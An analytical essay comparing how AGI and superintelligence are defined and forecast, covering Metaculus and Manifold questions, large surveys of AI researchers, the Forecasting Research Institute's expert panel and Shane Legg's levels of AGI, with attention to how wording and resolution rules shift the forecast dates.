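Some critics think the question's criteria are too easy to meet. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders bet on whether the market's creator will find it absurd to call the first system to meet them AGI. The creator's rough standard is whether anything except scale and resources would stop the system from running a company or developing new medicines. Traders put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%, although very few had taken part.

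The best reason for this view is that these tests, like the weak AGI ones, are mostly short. The Turing test lasts two hours, and a programming exercise usually takes less. Only the car is a long project, and someone else has already planned it and written down every step. Ånestrand also warns that a system could pass every test and still be unable to act independently enough to replace human workers.

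Other critics think the question is too hard, mainly because of the robot. An AI that could do all the desk work of lawyers, programmers and scientists would still fail if no robotic hand could hold a small enough screw. The phrase "when equipped with appropriate actuators" seems meant to test the AI's intelligence and assume the hardware exists, but someone has to build that hardware before anyone can give a demonstration.

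The Turing test can also cause delay. A comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post by a group of forecasters, points out that judges might still be able to tell an AI from a person long after it had transformed the economy. The comment adds that an AI could pass the test but have little economic effect, for example because it cost more than the workers it would replace.

There is a decent case for keeping the robotics requirement. Much human work is physical, and a system could meet a definition that ignores physical work while doing only part of what people do. Assembling the model car is also the only test in which the system must handle objects that slip, bend and break.

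Both criticisms seem right, because they concern different abilities. The question requires manual dexterity that most office work doesn't, and it leaves out the long, loosely defined projects that make up much of office work. "Full AGI" is therefore a misleading name for it. The April 2030 median is useful for estimating when robots will manage intricate assembly, but a poor guide to when AI could take over office jobs, which might happen years earlier or later.

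## Superintelligence measured against the humans of 2021

The Metaculus question on superintelligence has no list of tests like those for weak and full AGI. casens opened it on 30 December 2021 to ask how many months will separate the first weak AGI from the first "superintelligent AI". An AI qualifies if it can do any task that humans could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in each field. The examples include:

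- reaching the top ranks of professional e-sports and of physical sports;
- preparing and serving food;
- giving emotional support and psychotherapy;
- making scientific discoveries that could win a 2021 Nobel Prize;
- creating original art and entertainment;
- designing software and AI systems at a professional level.

These examples don't all require the same level of skill, since professional-level software design is well below the best in the field. The general rule presumably takes priority, so an AI that programmed only as well as an ordinary professional would not meet the definition.

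The AI may do the tasks itself or design sub-agents to do them. It could design robots that beat professional footballers and other robots that excel at brain surgery, and neither kind would need the other's skills. By contrast, separate programs cobbled together don't count for the weak AGI question.

There may be no obvious moment when an improving AI becomes able to do everything, so the definition includes a seven-day rule. An AI is superintelligent if, for any task, it already has the ability or could learn or invent it in less than seven days. The rule assumes that the AI has internet access and that its computing power and other resources are similar to those of other AIs of its time.

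The seven-day rule allows ample time to learn skills that software can practice. If 10,000 copies of a model practiced for seven days, they would accumulate about 190 years of experience. The rule helps much less when a robot needs a better hand, because someone has to manufacture the hand. It also fixes only the human side of the comparison, so an AI built in 2040 may use 2040 computing power, whatever it costs, to match the people of 2021.

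Nobody could test a system on every human task, so the question relies on a widespread consensus in the media and among historians. This makes the exact wording less important than it looks, because journalists might well declare that superintelligence had arrived after a series of great scientific discoveries, without checking whether the system could also do unrelated tasks such as playing football.

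### Why the definition fixes a year

People perform better when they use AI, so a comparison with current experts is partly a comparison with AI. If a new model does no better than the best doctors, and those doctors all use last year's model, we learn little about how the new model compares with a doctor working alone. Using the humans of a fixed year, such as 2021, as the benchmark removes most of this problem.

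Human performance also rises for other reasons. The men's marathon record in 2021 was 2:01:39, and Kelvin Kiptum lowered it to 2:00:35 in 2023. A robot that ran a marathon in 2:01:00 would beat the 2021 record but not Kiptum's. Because officials recorded the times, anyone could still make the 2021 comparison decades later.

A fixed standard also helps forecasters. The superintelligence question doesn't close until 2150, and with a moving standard they would have to predict how good both people and AI will become. A survey can also fix the year implicitly. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a late 2019 survey that defined human-level machine intelligence by the tasks humans can do "currently". This set the standard at what humans could do in 2019, but the same wording in a later survey would set a different one.

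Comparing superintelligence with the best humans, rather than typical ones, also avoids a problem of definition. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* argues that beating "most humans" at coding or chess isn't a well-defined achievement, because most people have almost no experience of most skilled tasks.

The definition doesn't specify which tools the humans of 2021 may use, and some experts already used AI by then. Chess professionals prepared with programs far stronger than themselves, and biologists could run AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

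### One task and three reference populations

Suppose the task is to find as many serious security flaws as possible in a large program within a week. In this invented example, the best specialists of 2021 find 10. Current specialists working without AI find 12, because they have learned new techniques since then. Other current specialists use the latest AI and add any flaws it misses.

| Year | AI alone | Experts of 2021 | Current experts without AI | Current experts with AI |
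| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 17 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 40 | 10 | 12 | 43 |
| 4 | 80 | 10 | 12 | 80 |

The AI matches the experts of 2021 in year 1, overtakes current unaided experts in year 2 and matches AI-assisted experts in year 4, so the choice of comparison group alone can move the milestone by three years.

A definition of superintelligence that compares an AI with AI-assisted experts has to specify which AI the experts use. If they use the same AI, they can always submit its output unchanged, so the AI can match them only once they have nothing useful to add, and can outperform them only if their involvement makes the result worse. If they use an older AI, a new model might outperform them easily.

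An AI could meet the 2021 standard and still do worse than experts who use AI. A company that dismissed its security staff in year 2 would find 20 flaws instead of 25, even though AI would have matched humans on this task a year earlier under the Metaculus definition. The 2021 standard measures AI progress well, but it is a poor guide to whether people can still contribute.

### The costs of a fixed year

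Discoveries from 2021 and earlier are now in the training data. For example, Benjamin List and David MacMillan won the 2021 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for using small organic molecules as catalysts, work they had published in 2000. The training data of any model trained on the web probably includes descriptions of this work, so a "rediscovery" would be weak evidence that the model could have made the discovery itself. Developers could train a model only on texts from before 2000, but that would be a different and probably weaker model.

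Problems that nobody had solved by 2021 make a better test. OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is much stronger evidence than a rediscovery would be, because there was no answer to remember. The test works well in mathematics, where people agree on which problems are open and can check a proof. It works less well in chemistry or medicine, where the importance of a discovery may take years to emerge (List and MacMillan waited two decades for their Nobel Prize).

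Hindsight also gives a later AI an advantage. An AI built in 2030 will know nine years of science that the best researchers of 2021 did not. An ordinary researcher of 2030 would beat them on some questions for the same reason, without being more capable.

It will also get harder to find people who work as experts did in 2021. Younger specialists may never have worked without AI, and older ones may lose the habit. If their unaided skills decline, the AI will look better in a test against them than it would have against the experts of 2021. Old records can replace live opponents in chess and athletics, but nobody has a comparable record of how well the best psychotherapists of 2021 treated their patients. For many tasks, then, nobody can measure the 2021 level any more, even though the definition fixes it.

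The definition also leaves out work that people took up after 2021, such as supervising large teams of AI agents. This omission seems minor, because an AI that could learn within a week any skill people had in 2021 could probably learn most newer ones too.

The physical tasks are a much bigger problem. The model car in the full AGI question requires patient work at a table, whereas professional football requires a robot to sprint, balance and react to opponents without injuring them. Metaculus tags the superintelligence question with RoboCup, a robot football tournament whose organizers hope robots will beat the human World Cup champions by 2050. If AI matched the best humans at all cognitive work in 2030 and robots reached the level of professional footballers in 2045, superintelligence would arrive in 2045 under this definition, even though AI might by then have been doing most of the world's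 science for fifteen years.

The definition may be less demanding than this, because the AI only has to be capable of designing suitable sub-agents. A lenient reader could accept a design for a robot footballer that nobody had built. But it would be hard to know that the design worked without building it, and a week is very little time to do that. On a strict reading, most of the hardware has to exist already.

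The delay might also be short. An AI as good as the best engineers of 2021 in every field, running as many thousands of copies, could speed up robotics greatly. Forecasters who expect superintelligence within two or three years of weak AGI probably assume something like this or ignore sports.

### Matching humans and greatly exceeding them

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence differently in 2014. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes his definition, under which a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in "virtually all" the areas that matter.

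Bostrom's definition is harder to meet in one respect, because an AI that only tied with the best human in every field would meet Metaculus's definition but not his. It is easier in other respects, because it covers only cognitive performance, so an AI without access to robots could qualify, and because "virtually all" allows a few failures. Either milestone could therefore come first. Bostrom's definition also sets no date for the humans in the comparison, so it is unclear whether they may use AI.

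"Greatly exceeds" is difficult to turn into a number. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a test in which an AI and teams of human experts attempt the same families of tasks under the same constraints. For each family, the AI's margin is

m = (A − H) ÷ (s ÷ √n)

where A and H are the average scores of the AI and the experts, s is the standard deviation of the difference between them from task to task, and n is the number of tasks. A superintelligence has to reach a threshold, for example 2, in every family. It must also meet other conditions, including sustained self-improvement.

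This margin measures how confident the testers can be that the AI is better, rather than how much better it is. Suppose the AI leads by an average of 1 point out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10 points. It fails with 100 tasks, where m is 1, but passes with 400 similar tasks, where m is 2. The rules also let testers use the best automated systems in place of human experts, so two equally superhuman AIs could each prevent the other from qualifying.

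Requiring superintelligence to exceed people greatly, rather than just exceed them, can add years to a forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates the wait for both, starting from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The median wait is 4 years for AI that clearly outdoes the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten. It is 10 years for what the post calls Bostromian superintelligence, an AI that could achieve a century of technological progress in one year if it had its own labs and factories. The 75th percentiles are further apart, at 10 and 50 years.

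According to the post, the wait should be longer in the second case mainly because inventors usually have to tinker with one generation of technology before they can develop the next. If each generation takes more than a year to spread, no amount of intelligence could fit a hundred years of progress into one year. But self-improving AI could shorten both intervals.

As of 2026, Metaculus forecasters expect an interval of a little over two years, shorter than either. This is odd because their interval probably starts earlier, when an AI passes four fairly short tests, and ends only when AI can do every task, including the physical ones. Some of the difference between the forecasts must reflect real disagreement about the pace of progress, but it also suggests that many Metaculus forecasters have something less demanding in mind than the written definition.

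### The superintelligent oracle

An older Metaculus question, which Barnett opened on 5 May 2020, is about how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first "superintelligent oracle". In writing about AI, an oracle usually means a system that answers questions but doesn't act in the world. An oracle in this sense would not have to cook, play football or control a robot.

In late October 2025, the median was 22.4 months for the oracle and 32.8 months for superintelligent AI. If forecasters took both definitions literally, they expected the physical and practical tasks to add less than a year. A year earlier, the medians were 19.7 and 42.2 months, a difference of almost two years.

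The full forecast distributions are hard to reconcile. In October 2025, the 75th percentile was 159 months for the oracle but 135 months for superintelligent AI. Anything that can do every human task can also answer questions, so the oracle should be at least as likely to arrive by any given date. The most likely explanation is that different people answered the two questions, as 240 people forecast the oracle and 332 forecast superintelligent AI. The ten-month difference between the medians is therefore weak evidence about how long the physical tasks will take.

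The Metaculus user Haifisch asked, *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?* In autumn 2024, forecasters gave a 77% chance that it would. The other 23% is reasonable if one system might reach both milestones at once, or if an oracle has to be built only to answer questions.

### How the forecast interval has moved

The median interval from weak AGI to superintelligent AI fell by a third between November 2024 and the latest Metaculus listing, though not steadily.

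| Date of forecast | Median, in months | Middle half, in months | Forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | 42.2 | 12.1 to 141.6 | 283 |
| July 2025 | 29.9 | 8.2 to 120 | 320 |
| Late October 2025 | 32.8 | 9.5 to 135 | 332 |
| Late July or late October 2026 | 28.1 | 8.5 to 117 | 357 |

Forecasters must have changed their minds, or the 74 who joined must have expected a shorter interval, because the passing of time can't explain this fall. The median for weak AGI gets later as early dates pass without a result, but this question counts months from the arrival of weak AGI, which hasn't happened yet, so a forecast of 28 months still means 28 months after weak AGI.

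Forecasters also don't seem to have shortened the interval just because they expected weak AGI later. The median date for weak AGI was 2 October 2027 in November 2024 and 3 September 2027 in the latest listing, though it dipped into 2026 in between. Adding each interval to the weak AGI date in the same forecast gives April 2031 for superintelligence in the older forecast and January 2030 in the newer one. The newer date is earlier than the median for full AGI in the same listing, although a superintelligence would have to be able to build the model car required for full AGI.

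These sums are rough because medians don't add exactly. Suppose the wait for weak AGI is equally likely to be 0, 11 or 37 months, and the interval after it is equally likely to be 8, 28 or 117 months. The two medians add up to 39 months. But if the wait and the interval are independent, the nine possible totals have a median of 45 months, because the long upper tail pushes the total later.

That tail is very long. In the latest listing, forecasters gave a 25% chance that the interval would be under 8.5 months and a 25% chance that it would be over 117 months, nearly ten years. Between November 2024 and July 2025, the median fell by a year, while the chance of an interval beyond 50 years rose from 10.7% to 12.1%. Perhaps some forecasters took the physical tasks seriously and others didn't. Forecasters disagree too widely for the median of 28 months to represent a shared expectation.

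Earlier figures varied even more. *Superintelligence*, a collection of passages from Astral Codex Ten, includes a Metaculus forecast of 41 months, made when its forecasters expected AGI in 2029. A reader quoted in *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* cited about 10 months. It is unclear whether these figures came from the oracle question or the later one, so they don't establish a trend.

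### When the clock cannot start

The months question depends on the date of weak AGI, so it can remain unresolved even after a superintelligence exists. A proposed bet shows why this can matter. In January 2025, *Experts’ AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offered an inflation-adjusted $10,000 bet against anyone who expected superintelligence soon. The post's author would pay if the Metaculus question resolved unambiguously by the end of 2028, and the other person would pay if it hadn't resolved by then.

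One commenter on the post objected that the definition of weak AGI was ambiguous, so the question might never resolve properly, even if someone built a superintelligence. The author replied that the bet concerned only the date of superintelligence, and that no money would change hands if the question resolved as Ambiguous.

Neither reply removes the problem, because the terms depend on whether the question resolves, and a question can stay open without anyone ruling it Ambiguous. Suppose a superintelligence appeared in June 2028, but Metaculus still hadn't accepted any Turing test as good enough for weak AGI. If the months question remained open at the end of the year, the person who had correctly predicted superintelligence would owe $10,000.

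Another commenter thought the bet was unattractive even for someone who expected superintelligence soon, because superintelligence might cause a disaster that made the winnings worthless or impossible to collect. The author calculated that someone with a 60% chance of winning, and an 80% chance of being paid after winning, would still make an average profit of 8% of the stake, but would lose an average of 10% if the chance of winning were 50%. The author suspected that people declined because they didn't really believe in short timelines. But the open question and the payment risk were good reasons to decline, so the lack of takers is poor evidence of what people believed.

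A superintelligence could presumably pass the weak AGI tests itself, which would give Metaculus administrators a way to settle the matter. They would still have to decide whether an earlier system had qualified, and the same history of AI could produce different intervals depending on their decision. If superintelligence arrived on 1 January 2030, dating weak AGI to September 2026 would make the interval 40 months, and dating it to September 2029 would make it 4 months. The interval could be close to zero if no earlier system had taken the tests.

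The Manifold market on the time between AGI and superintelligence avoids this deadlock because its monthly poll doesn't depend on any tests. When the market opened, the trend in the votes pointed to a majority for weak AGI in February 2025, about 31 months before the latest Metaculus median for the same milestone. That difference is longer than the interval Metaculus forecasters expect between weak AGI and superintelligence.

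## Surveys of researchers and forecasters

The largest survey of AI researchers took place in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. The journal version came out in October 2025. In July 2025, Katja Grace replied to a forum question from AlexChalk (2025) that the findings of a 2024 survey "should be out soon", but they don't seem to have appeared.

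Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in their preprint that about 15% of the researchers they reached replied, for a reward of $50. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The shortage of highly cited researchers probably matters little, because citation counts had no significant effect on the forecasts. Geography mattered more, as people who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

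### Tasks by 2047, occupations by 2116

Some respondents were asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others were asked about the full automation of labor, which requires machines to meet the same standard in every occupation. Both definitions included instructions to ignore jobs such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

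Half of the respondents gave the number of years within which they thought the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 instead of 50 for HLMI). Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. The median of 2047 for HLMI is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%, which is not the same as the typical researcher's answer. If three researchers put the chance by some year at 5%, 20% and 95%, the average is 40%, twice the middle answer.

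| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation, 10% chance | Full automation, 50% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

These are the preprint's figures. The journal version has 2136 instead of 2138.

The median forecast for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT launched. The forecast for full automation moved 48 years earlier. But the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, moved only one year earlier on average. Respondents already expected most of those tasks within about a decade, so there was less room for change. Even in proportional terms, though, the expected wait for a typical task shrank much less than the wait for HLMI, which fell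 by about a third. The events of that year seem to have changed researchers' general impression of AI more than their views about particular abilities.

Some of the task forecasts already look far too late. In 2023 respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Three years later, OpenAI announced its solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. The survey's task allows no human help beyond the initial request, so OpenAI's result may not match it exactly, but an error of two decades is large enough that the forecast still looks too late.

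### Why the date for occupations is so late

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Since jobs consist of tasks, such machines should also be able to do every job, and HLMI should arrive no earlier than full automation. But the forecasts put HLMI 77 years before full automation in the 2016 survey, 104 years before it in the 2022 survey and 69 years before it in the 2023 survey. Taken literally as a forecast of capability, the latest gap would mean that machines could do every task in a nurse's job about seven decades before they could do the whole job.

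Grace and colleagues assigned the two questions at random, so different people answered them, 1,714 for HLMI and 774 for full automation. The difference in respondents can't explain the gap, because the assignment was random and a similar gap appeared three times. No individual researcher need have contradicted themselves. But random groups of this size should hold much the same mix of views, so many of the people who gave early dates for tasks would presumably have given late ones for occupations.

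Asking for probabilities rather than years also changes the answers. For HLMI, people who supplied the years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, and people who supplied the probabilities reached it after 34. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias*, from the group that runs these surveys, reports the same pattern among paid online workers and doesn't know which format is more reliable. However, both formats appeared in both groups, and the gap exists within each. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the middle answers before any curve fitting:

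| Question | HLMI (tasks) | Full automation (occupations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

These answers also give little support for the exact year 2116. Respondents who answered in probabilities weren't asked about any date after 2073, so their contribution to the later years comes from the fitted curves, which assume that full automation is certain to happen eventually. *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a LessWrong post by a former employee of AI Impacts, treats 2116 as roughly equivalent to "maybe never". Adamczewski also found that for 2080 and 2100 many researchers were close to 0% and many others close to 100%, so a date in the middle describes few of them.

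The remaining explanations are about how respondents understood the wording. Only the HLMI question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This difference could explain the gap only if researchers expected a disaster that would set AI back by decades. According to the LessWrong post, they probably didn't, and probably not many respondents read the instructions closely enough for the clause to matter.

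Some respondents may have answered the occupation question as if it were about adoption, despite the instruction not to. Some indirect evidence comes from Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed the survey for RAND and made this mistake themselves when they described full automation as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". They are professional analysts, so a researcher who spends 16 minutes on the whole questionnaire could also make it.

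Another possibility is that people thought of a task as narrow and well specified, and of an occupation as including vague responsibilities as well. The LessWrong post's best guess is along these lines. A variant is that "occupation" made people think of manual work and "task" didn't. The survey gives some evidence against this variant, because most respondents don't seem to have had manual work in mind when asked which existing job would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. Surgeons and other healthcare workers came third.

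The examples that came first may also have affected the answers. Before giving a date for full automation, people had to estimate when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. This made them think about the binding criterion, the condition that is met last and so sets the date of the whole milestone. The HLMI question had no such prompt. Researchers also expected AI to do most of the survey's specific tasks soon. They forecast HLMI in 24 years and the solution of a famous mathematical problem in 27, although HLMI is supposed to cover every task. Those two forecasts came mostly from different people, and it is debatable whether a problem that no human has solved counts as a human task, but many people seem to have forecast "every task" without looking for the hardest one.

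The LessWrong post proposes checking whether people who happened to receive harder example tasks gave later dates for HLMI. The examples, the meaning of "task" and confusion with adoption probably all contributed to the gap, but without that analysis it is hard to say how much each did.

Grace and colleagues also used a less direct method, asking respondents how far AI had progressed toward human-level performance in their own area and projecting that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This is weak support for the earlier date because it covers only fields in which AI researchers work and assumes that the remaining progress will be no harder than the progress so far.

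Most people who cite the survey report only its forecast for tasks (HLMI). Adamczewski checked 20 papers and found seven that gave either date, of which six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. He suggests pooling the two forecasts, which gives a median of 2073, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling prevents people from choosing the date they prefer, but if the two groups had different events in mind, the pooled median doesn't predict when either event will happen.

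### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Researchers have also estimated how long AI would take to go from human level to far above it. Their answers in surveys from 2012 to 2023 are now a historical record, since they predate most of the progress described above.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. Their paper, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a much lower bar than Grace and colleagues later set for the same term. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was that AI that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would exist within 2 years of high-level machine intelligence, and within 30 years. The median answers were 10% and 75%.

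The 75% depends heavily on who replied. The medians were 15% and 90% among the 72 people who had attended conferences on AGI (42% of the sample), and 5% and 50% among 29 of the most-cited authors in AI. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that the AGI group was the most willing to respond, and that people who work on general intelligence may be predisposed to expect it early.

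Grace and colleagues asked a similar question in 2016, 2022 and 2023, about AI "vastly better" than humans at all professions. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that such AI would exist within 2 years of HLMI and a 60% chance within 30 years. The 2016 figures were 10% and 50%. Respondents gave higher chances to an explosive increase in the rate of technological progress, at 20% within 2 years and 80% within 30. A third question concerned the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster in under five years. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

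None of these surveys asked for a median interval, but the answers allow a rough estimate. If the probability between 2 and 30 years is spread evenly, the cumulative probability reaches 50% after about 24 years in the 2023 survey and about 19 years in Müller and Bostrom's. Metaculus forecasters expect a little over two years. Müller and Bostrom measured the interval from typical human performance in most professions, while Grace and colleagues measured it from better than human performance in every task. The second starting point is much more advanced, so the interval after it should be much shorter, but it is not. This suggests that respondents had a general picture of "human-level AI, then something far beyond it" and paid little attention to the starting point in each definition.

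Recent studies ask about the pace of AI progress rather than the arrival of superintelligence. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot survey of 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. One question was whether AI would soon make as much progress in two years as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The estimate rose to 18% in a scenario where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. With so few participants, one or two different answers could change these medians considerably.

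Researchers also seem to disagree in interviews. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), all but two participants were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as the natural result of automating AI research, but they differed widely on when it would happen and how fast.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert and amateur forecasters, asked a standing panel a question about AGI in April and May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a US government forecasting tournament.

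The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks;
- it costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

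A footnote in the same post describes the target as beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". That is a different standard, since the best person in a profession may be far ahead of the 90th percentile.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

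An 80% chance of AGI this century and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes at all, give only a 40% overall chance that it comes by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens around 2057 or 2058 if the probability between 2050 and 2065 is spread evenly. This calculation is rough because the median answers to separate questions needn't come from the same people, but 2050 is about seven years too early as the experts' even-odds date for AGI.

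The panel's AGI looks much easier to build than HLMI. It needs no physical skills, may fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and may cost up to five times as much as a person, whereas HLMI must be cheaper than a person. If a lawyer costs $100 an hour, an AI that does the same work for $400 could count as AGI but not as HLMI. Yet the panel's date is later than the 2047 that AI authors gave for HLMI in 2023, and it would be later still if it included the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The comparison is loose because the two groups differ and their answers were combined in different ways. Still, the choice of forecasters seems to have affected the date more than the large difference in definition did.

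Part of the delay might come from how the question is resolved. It asks when more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, so people could be forecasting a slow change of opinion as well as the technology. The panel is a three-year project, according to a summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, so someone would have to reconvene it for a vote in 2050. An earlier question, about which of three scenarios would best describe AI progress by 2030, raised a similar problem. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticized its framing, and other critics objected that a prediction of how panelists will vote isn't a probability that the scenario will happen. The institute revised its report. The AGI question does ask for a probability, but it is still the probability of a vote.

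The panel may also underestimate how fast AI will progress. In an earlier round, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that an OpenAI model reached 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. In the 2026 round, experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would manage software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. Before that survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3.1 hours. Both errors point towards an earlier date, though experts who are wrong about programming aren't necessarily wrong about every office job.

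### One tournament, three definitions

The institute's 2022 tournament used several definitions, so it shows more directly how much the definition matters. It involved 80 superforecasters and 89 experts over four months, though far fewer answered each question about AI.

One question listed four tests, similar to those in the full AGI question on Metaculus but with Montezuma's Revenge instead of the model car. The institute and Rose Hadshar report medians of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts.

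Another question used no tests and asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. Superforecasters gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050 and a 74.8% chance by 2100, and experts gave 45.5% and 85%. If the probability rises evenly between those years, the superforecasters reach 50% around 2077 and the experts around 2056. On that assumption, forecasters expected a system to pass the tests 10 to 17 years before Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed.

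That order makes sense if passing four short tests requires much less than general intelligence. But the Bostrom question adds a different uncertainty, because forecasters must predict one philosopher's standards decades ahead. The 2026 panel replaces the single judge with a majority vote and defines AGI much more clearly, using a percentile, a cost limit and a fixed year of 2025, although the panelists would still have to use their judgment.

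Superforecasters expected AGI later than experts did on both tournament questions. By 2026, they expected it slightly earlier than experts did. The change in definition can't easily explain the reversal, since both groups forecast the same event each time, but the institute did recruit a different set of experts for the panel.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants about another version of AGI, in which cheap AI can fully substitute for human labor or transforms the world to a comparable degree. Superforecasters gave it a 13% chance by 2070 and experts 25%, compared with the roughly 42% and 61% implied by the forecasts about Bostrom. The change of definition seems to have cut the probability by more than half, even though participants answered the later survey between November 2022 and February 2023, when the release of ChatGPT should, if anything, have made them expect AGI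 sooner. However, they had no reward for accuracy this time, and not all of them had answered the Bostrom question.

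## Milestones defined by how much of human ability is covered

The surveys define human-level AI by comparing it with workers. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, instead asks how much of human cognition an AI can match, whatever its economic value. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast episode from December of that year, Legg described three levels:

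- minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can do;
- full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as a new theory in physics or a great symphony;
- superintelligence is as general as AGI but far beyond what humans can reach.

Legg sets the lowest bar at typical human ability because a lower bar would include systems that fail at things we expect almost anyone to manage, while a much higher one would exclude many people, who presumably have general intelligence.

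Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it, so between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI came in 2028. The 2028 date goes back to a 2009 blog post. Sixteen years without AGI should have pushed the date later, as the passing of time did to the weak AGI median on Metaculus. Legg kept the date, so Legg must either have found progress faster than expected or not have reconsidered.

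Legg gave much less support for the interval, which he stated in a couple of sentences without a calculation or any indication of how likely a longer wait was. His definition of full AGI also differs greatly from the one in the Metaculus question. It requires no robot but has to match the greatest human thinkers, so it is close to the Metaculus definition of superintelligence without the physical tasks. Legg's interval is therefore better compared with the 28 months that Metaculus forecasters expect between weak AGI and superintelligence. Minimal AGI is far more advanced than a system that can pass the four short tests for weak AGI, so Legg's interval should be shorter than 28 months, but it is longer.

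Legg has tried several times to define superintelligence and found serious problems with every attempt. The argument for expecting it is that computers have physical advantages over brains. A brain runs on about 20 watts and sends signals at about 30 metres a second, while a data center can draw 200 megawatts and send signals at the speed of light, an advantage of about ten million to one in each case. That is a good reason to doubt that human intelligence is the upper limit, but it doesn't show when machines will exceed it.

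### Testing for minimal AGI

Legg would test for minimal AGI in two phases. In the first, the AI attempts a large collection of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which the testers know how well people typically do. If it fails any of them, it isn't minimal AGI. In the second, a team spends a month or two looking for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI can't. The team may examine the system's internals. If the team still finds nothing after a few months, Legg would accept that minimal AGI had arrived for most practical purposes.

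The second phase makes it hard for a developer to pass by training for known tests. But the testers would need a rule about repeat attempts, because an AI that got each of 1,000 tasks right 99.9% of the time would have only a 37% chance of getting them all right. Somebody would also have to decide what people can "typically" do. If 60% of adults can work out a percentage discount in their heads, it is unclear whether an AI that can't do it has failed.

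Legg also co-wrote *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which contains a more detailed plan for the first phase. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would compare an AI with a representative sample of adults who had finished upper secondary school, and report a separate result for each faculty. Two notable results would be scoring above the human median on all ten faculties and scoring at the 99th percentile on all ten.

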